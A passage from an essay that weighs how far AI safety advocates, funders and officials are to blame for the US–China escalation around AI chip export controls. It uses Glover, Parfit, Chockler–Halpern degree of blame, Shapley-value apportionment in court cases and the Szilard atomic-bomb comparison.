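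Suppose, with invented numbers, that the controls raise the risk of a catastrophe by 1 percentage point, through conflict and lost cooperation. Suppose also that the longer lead lowers the risk by 4 points if the United States uses it to be careful, and by nothing if it doesn't. If p is the probability that it does, then

change in risk = 1 − 4p percentage points

The controls reduce the risk only if p is above 25%. Someone who puts p at 50% would estimate that the controls lower the risk by 1 point, and someone who puts it at 10% would estimate that they raise it by 0.6 points. If the advocates were responsible for half of the controls' effect, their own effect on the risk is half of each figure.

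People also disagree about timing. Alexander expects China to need about ten years to catch up in chips. If AGI arrives well before then, the controls will have held China back during the period that mattered most, and a stronger Chinese chip industry in the 2030s will matter less. If AGI takes longer, China may reach it with its own chips and little reason to cooperate with the United States. The effect on the risk of war is just as uncertain. Reduced trade may leave China with less to lose from a war, but delaying China's overtaking of the United States may postpone a dangerous period.

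The safety movement has not settled the question either. After Trump allowed sales of the H200, EA Forum member alesziegler wrote that many people they respected thought the decision was very bad for humanity, but that the arguments for that view "just don't make sense".

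## Who can be blamed for escalation

Even if the chip controls made the US–China rivalry more dangerous, not everyone who helped bring them about would necessarily deserve blame. People can contribute to a harm they had no reason to expect, or accept a risk for good reasons. They can also do something wrong that makes no difference, because somebody else would have caused the same harm. AI safety advocates can use this last point as a defence by saying that hawks would have imposed the controls anyway.

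### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, Glover (1975) considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this research, but points out, correctly, that another applicant would take the job. The same reasoning would excuse a hired killer, since someone else is always willing to do the work. Yet Glover thought the argument was hard to refute for anyone who judges acts by their consequences, as he largely did himself. He answered that people who use this excuse usually overlook some consequences.

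One mistake is to treat a tiny difference as no difference. An electric heater left on during a power shortage may lengthen everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Nobody notices, but the effect adds to that of other heaters. By contrast, a vote for a candidate who would have won anyway doesn't affect who wins. Glover imagined 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice what any one bandit took, but the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

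A policy paper can contribute both to a chip rule and to hostility between the two countries. If hawks already had enough support to get the rule, one more paper in favour of it did not change whether the rule was adopted. But each article that describes AI as a contest may add a little to the hostility. The excuse that it would have happened anyway could therefore hold for the rule but not for the hostility, unless a hawk would have written the same article.

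People also overlook what they would otherwise have done. Glover pointed out that a scientist with scruples who turned down the weapons job could look for more useful research, which the rival applicant would be less likely to do. Similarly, an analyst who worries about AI accidents but writes a paper on chip chokepoints has less time to write about accidents, which few hawks would write about. Refusing can also influence colleagues. Glover wrote that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less", though he conceded that an obscure scientist's refusal might have no such effect. CSET's analysts were not obscure, and their support may have made chip restrictions respectable to people who distrusted the usual hawks.

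Some effects also reinforce themselves. Glover's example is a small political party that loses votes, which makes it look hopeless and lose more. Trade restrictions can escalate in a similar way if each side's measures provoke the other's. Glover noted that it is usually impossible to tell where such a spiral begins, so nobody can be sure that an early contribution was harmless.

### Harming someone as a group

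Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, took a stricter view of the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither made him worse off, given what the other did. Parfit argued that both still acted wrongly, because an act can be wrong as one of a set of acts that together do harm. If hawks and advocates both pressed for the chip controls, and either group would have succeeded alone, neither can use the other as an excuse.

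Parfit then had to explain who belongs to the group. If the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but that doesn't make Astaire a killer. His rule limits the group to the smallest one whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

He tested the rule on two versions of a poisoning case. In both, X gives a man a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. In the first, Y would have killed the man even if X had done nothing, so X and Y are both in the group and both act wrongly. In the second, Y acts only because the man is already doomed, and the act that kills him also saves somebody else's life. X alone is to blame in that version, because the man would have lived if X had not poisoned him.

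The test for a policy paper that a hawk could have replaced is therefore what its author would have done if there had been no hawks. An author who wanted the controls anyway is like Y in the first version, while one who joined in only because some controls were inevitable, and used the opportunity to achieve something good, is like Y in the second. CSET's early papers fit the first version better, because Matheny, Flynn and Khan argued for equipment controls on their merits rather than as a way to make the best of a policy they disliked.

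Parfit's rule works less well when the hawk was only ready to write a similar paper. The harm would have been prevented only if the author and the hawk had both stayed silent, but the hawk did stay silent. Few people would blame the hawk for a paper the hawk never wrote, which leaves only the author to blame.

The rule also fails to identify a single group if, for example, three lobbies pushed for the controls and any two would have been enough to win them. Any two could have prevented the controls by holding back, so three different pairs tie as the smallest group. Parfit acknowledged this gap with the example of a rescue that needs four people and gets five.

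He later abandoned the appeal to sets of acts. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) wrote that "the mistake was mine" and defended judging each person's act separately. The draft distinguishes what would be right if someone knew all the facts from what is right given what they have reason to believe. In one example, floodwater is rising and ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, with an equal chance of each. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in one shaft and none if they are in the other, and the second gate does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. The rescuer should close the third gate, even though one of the others would have saved all ten.

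Parfit thought blame should depend on what people had reason to believe, so evidence that the chip controls turned out badly is not enough to blame their supporters. In the earlier invented example, the controls reduced the risk of catastrophe only if the chance that the United States would use its lead carefully was above 25%. A supporter who had good grounds for putting that chance at 50% would not deserve blame, even if the true figure was 10%.

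The 1988 draft also argues that only individuals can deserve blame, because only individuals make decisions. If that is right, a critic who blames effective altruism as a whole needs to show which of its members acted badly, given what they could have known.

### Degree of blame

Chockler and Halpern offer a way to put a number on this. Their degree of responsibility measures how close an actor came to being decisive. Their degree of blame is the degree of responsibility that the actor should have expected, given the actor's beliefs before acting:

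degree of blame = Σ (probability of a situation × degree of responsibility in that situation)

In one example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. One rifle has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows which one is live. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks the live bullets are equally likely to be in any rifle, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

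Suppose an analyst is deciding whether to publish a paper that calls for a chip ban, and the harm in question is Chinese retaliation. With invented numbers:

| What the analyst thinks might happen | Probability | Responsibility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation follows a ban that hawks could also have won alone | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Retaliation follows a ban that depended on the paper | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
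| The paper plays no part, or there is no retaliation | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Degree of blame | | | 0.55 |

This analyst thought there was an 80% chance that the paper would help cause retaliation. If the analyst had put that chance at 10% and kept the first two cases in the same proportion, the degree of blame would fall to about 0.07.

Ignorance doesn't always excuse someone from blame. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor whose patient dies because the doctor didn't know a drug was dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is zero given what the doctor actually believed, but a lawyer could reply that the danger was well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure. The degree of blame is high when it is based on the beliefs the doctor should have had. By that standard, if a careful analyst would have seen a 40% chance of contributing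 to retaliation, the complacent analyst's degree of blame rises from 0.07 to about 0.28.

Some harms of the chip ban were easy to foresee. Matheny and Flynn had warned in 2019 and 2020 that restricting chips would help China's chipmakers, and the Treasury raised the same objection inside the government. Former CSET analysts who supported the ban had therefore heard the warning from their own colleagues. They had much less reason to foresee China's rare-earth restrictions of 2025, which were mainly a response to a later president's tariffs.

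Degree of blame depends on what people believed beforehand, with the odd result that they can be blamed for outcomes they did not cause. A marksman who was certain of having the live bullets but fired a blank has a degree of blame of 1. Likewise, an analyst who expected a paper to bring about a harmful ban can be blamed even if nobody in government read it.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and alternatives out of their definition of blame. They have no doubt that, by this definition, President Truman was partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But they say that whether he acted wrongly also depends on what else he could have done and what would then have happened. Similarly, the analyst with a score of 0.55 may have been right to publish if the expected benefits were large enough.

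### How courts divide damages

Courts often have to divide the cost of an injury among several people who caused it. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) shows that the Shapley value can describe how courts do this. The Shapley value is the average of what each person adds over every possible order of joining. The paper concentrates on cases in which one person causes an injury and another makes it worse. Under the Shapley value, the first person pays for the original injury and half of the later damage, which would not have happened without that injury, and the second person pays the other half. A judge can then adjust the split of the later damage to reflect how badly each person behaved.

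In one example, an employee of Barclays Bank whose leg was weak from childhood polio tripped on the bank's badly maintained forecourt. A hospital then negligently advised her to have the leg amputated. In 2001 the Court of Appeal in London valued the damage from the fall at £53,945 and the damage from the amputation at £112,008. It held the bank responsible for all of the first amount and 25% of the second.

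| | Division by causation alone | The court's division |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | £109,949 | £81,947 |
| Hospital trust | £56,004 | £84,006 |

Both columns assume the same causes, but the hospital owes more in the second because the court thought its negligence was much more to blame for the amputation. *How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2024) treats causation and degree of misconduct as two distinct bases for dividing damage.

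The difference can be larger when there are more steps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that hawks did 10 units of harm with their early restrictions on Chinese companies, the officials behind the 2022 rule added 30, and a later administration added another 30. Suppose also that each step required the ones before it. The Shapley value divides the harm from each step equally among the group that took it and the groups that took the earlier steps. The hawks get 10 + 15 + 10 = 35, the 2022 officials get 15 + 10 = 25, and the later administration gets 10. The hawks get half of the total, although they did the least harm directly and had the least chance of foreseeing the rest. Even if this division describes the causes fairly, it would be a strange way to rank guilt.

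Ferey and Dehez also say a court should charge each person at least for the damage they would have caused alone, and at most for the damage they added to what the others would have caused. These limits contradict each other when either of two people would have caused all the damage alone, because each would then have to pay for at least all of it and at most none of it. In a separate paper, *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, they apply the Shapley value to such cases, so that two people who played the same part each pay half.

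Courts sometimes partly accept the excuse that the harm would have happened anyway. In a 1932 New Hampshire case that Ferey and Dehez discuss, a boy who lost his balance on a bridge grabbed a power company's exposed wires and died. The court greatly reduced what the company might owe because the fall would have badly injured him anyway, but the company had still been negligent.

The way courts divide damages is an imperfect model for blame over the chip controls, because by the time it does so, a court has already found that each person did something wrong. Publishing a policy paper or advising a president is usually lawful and often useful. The main dispute is whether the advocates did anything wrong, and a formula for dividing damages can't settle that.

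### Funders, authors, officials and teachers

In 2019 Open Philanthropy hoped that CSET would restrain the pursuit of technological superiority, which counts in its favour. It could hardly have predicted that some of CSET's staff would later help to design a ban on AI chips. It had less excuse for its grant of August 2021, because by then CSET had published its case for equipment controls and several CSET people had joined the White House. The grant could still have been a good decision, but its likely effects on China policy were no longer hard to foresee. Donors who paid for work on enforcing the chip controls in 2025 intended to strengthen them and knew that China had already retaliated. They should answer for the controls' effects from then on more than any other funder.

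CSET's researchers are responsible for what their papers recommended, which included controls on chipmaking equipment but not a general ban on AI chips. It would be unfair to blame the papers for a ban that contradicted them, although they did help make chokepoints a familiar idea. US officials were already pressing the Dutch over ASML's machines, so the equipment controls were the recommendation most likely to have been pursued without CSET. People who changed their advice after joining the government, as Khan seems to have done, should answer for the later advice as officials.

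Officials had the most influence on the chip ban and the best information about its risks, but they also had duties that a think-tank author doesn't have. Buchanan and Chhabra worked for an elected president, and an adviser who believed a policy was vital to national security would have failed in the job by staying silent. Biden heard the objections and made the decision, so he bears at least as much responsibility as his staff. Holding office only partly excuses Buchanan and Chhabra, though, because they helped devise the ban and pressed for it for more than a year.

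The published justification for the rule was mostly about weapons. If it was true but left out officials' interest in language models, Congress and the public had less chance to judge the real argument for the policy. Officials could then also be fairly criticised for a lack of candour, even if the policy was right.

The case against those who taught or funded a later hawk is much weaker. Leopold Aschenbrenner's mentors and employers in the safety movement may have been necessary for "Situational Awareness", but he chose what to write. In the Barclays case, the bank remained liable despite the hospital's later negligence, but the bank had itself been negligent, and teaching a talented young researcher is not negligent. If a mentor had thought there was a 1% chance that a student would help to start an arms race, and the mentor's responsibility would be 1/2 if it happened, the mentor's degree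 of blame would be 0.005. People who promoted the essay after reading it had much more reason to expect its effects, so they are more to blame.

### Taking part to prevent something worse

Advocates sometimes reply that they took part to make a bad policy better, which can be a good reason. Glover discusses an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives but offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. Glover thought the visitor should accept, because refusing would put the visitor's moral purity ahead of other people's lives.

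The visitor knows what will happen if he refuses, but a policy adviser has to guess and may want to believe that taking part helps. Glover also imagined a scientist who takes the weapons job to hold back the research by working slowly. He warned that it is hard to keep such a long deception from corrupting the rest of one's life.

The defence that safety advocates prevented something worse doesn't fit the AI-chip ban well. The former CSET staff argued for wider controls than the economic departments wanted. They may have been right, but they weren't softening a harsher plan. The defence is more plausible for their work as a whole. An advocate who took a White House post to keep out someone keener on military AI could have reduced the risk even while supporting chip controls. That depends on who the other candidates were, and there is little public evidence about them.

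### Credit and blame

Critics often demand that anyone who claims credit for the export controls also accept blame for the harm the controls did. They are right about causation, since the same influence produced both the controls and the harm. CSET and RAND's president have each said that their researchers had some influence on export controls. An organisation that tells its donors or staff it had influence can't consistently tell its critics that it made no difference.

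The demand applies only to the part of the policy that someone influenced. A researcher who improved enforcement of the controls in 2025 is not responsible for China's reaction to the original rule. A false boast does not make anyone responsible for harm either, so an organisation that exaggerated its influence on the controls may deserve neither credit nor blame for their effects, though the boast is evidence that it approved of them.

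Moral blame and praise also differ in a way that causing harm and causing benefit do not. Someone who foresaw a harm and went ahead can deserve blame without having wanted it, but someone who foresaw a benefit and didn't care about it deserves little praise. An official who supported the chip ban only to weaken China would deserve little praise if it also made AI safer. An advocate who supported it for safety could deserve praise for that aim and some blame for ignoring the Treasury's warnings.

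To be consistent, critics who blame the safety movement for producing Aschenbrenner should also credit it with producing people who opposed a race to AGI, such as Max Tegmark and Dan Hendrycks.

### Szilard and the atomic bomb

In "Are you really in a race?", a 2022 essay on the EA Forum, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield uses the history of the atomic bomb to warn people working on AI. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, feared that Germany would build a bomb first, so in 1939 he helped draft the Albert Einstein letter that alerted President Roosevelt. Germany decided against a full-scale bomb programme in 1942, the year the Manhattan Project began. Belfield argues that good and very able people sped up a dangerous technology to win a race that the other side was not running. He makes the same point about Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND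 during the scare over the imaginary missile gap.

Szilard could have used the excuse that Glover examined. British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible, and their report helped to persuade Washington, so the United States might well have built one without him. He also had good reason to be afraid in 1939, because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission only months earlier and Germany was about to start a war. Given what he knew then, he deserves little blame for the letter.

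It is harder to excuse people who kept working on the bomb after the reason for it had gone. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, when he learned that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Szilard himself organised a petition in July 1945 asking Truman not to bomb Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving Japan a chance to accept them, but it had no effect.

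Belfield advises people who think they are in a race to check whether they really are. CSET did this kind of checking when it estimated Chinese spending on AI research. The comparison with Szilard fits Aschenbrenner and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission better than it fits CSET, because both urged the United States to build a powerful technology before its rival did. The commission did so with almost no evidence that China was racing to AGI.

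The comparison with Szilard fails for the chip controls in several ways. The controls were meant to slow a rival, whereas Szilard wanted his own side to build the weapon. In 1939 he was one of the few people who understood what a chain reaction could do, while anyone who studied the chip industry could see that a few countries made nearly all the equipment. The United States was also not at war with China, and had much more to lose from ending trade and cooperation. Finally, the results of Szilard's work are known, while the worst harms critics fear from the controls, such as a war over Taiwan, have not happened.

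The loss of control is a closer parallel. Once the Army took over the bomb project, Szilard had almost no say in how the government used the weapon. The former CSET analysts helped give the president the power to decide which AI chips China could buy, and by 2026 a president hostile to the safety movement was using that power to approve sales they opposed.
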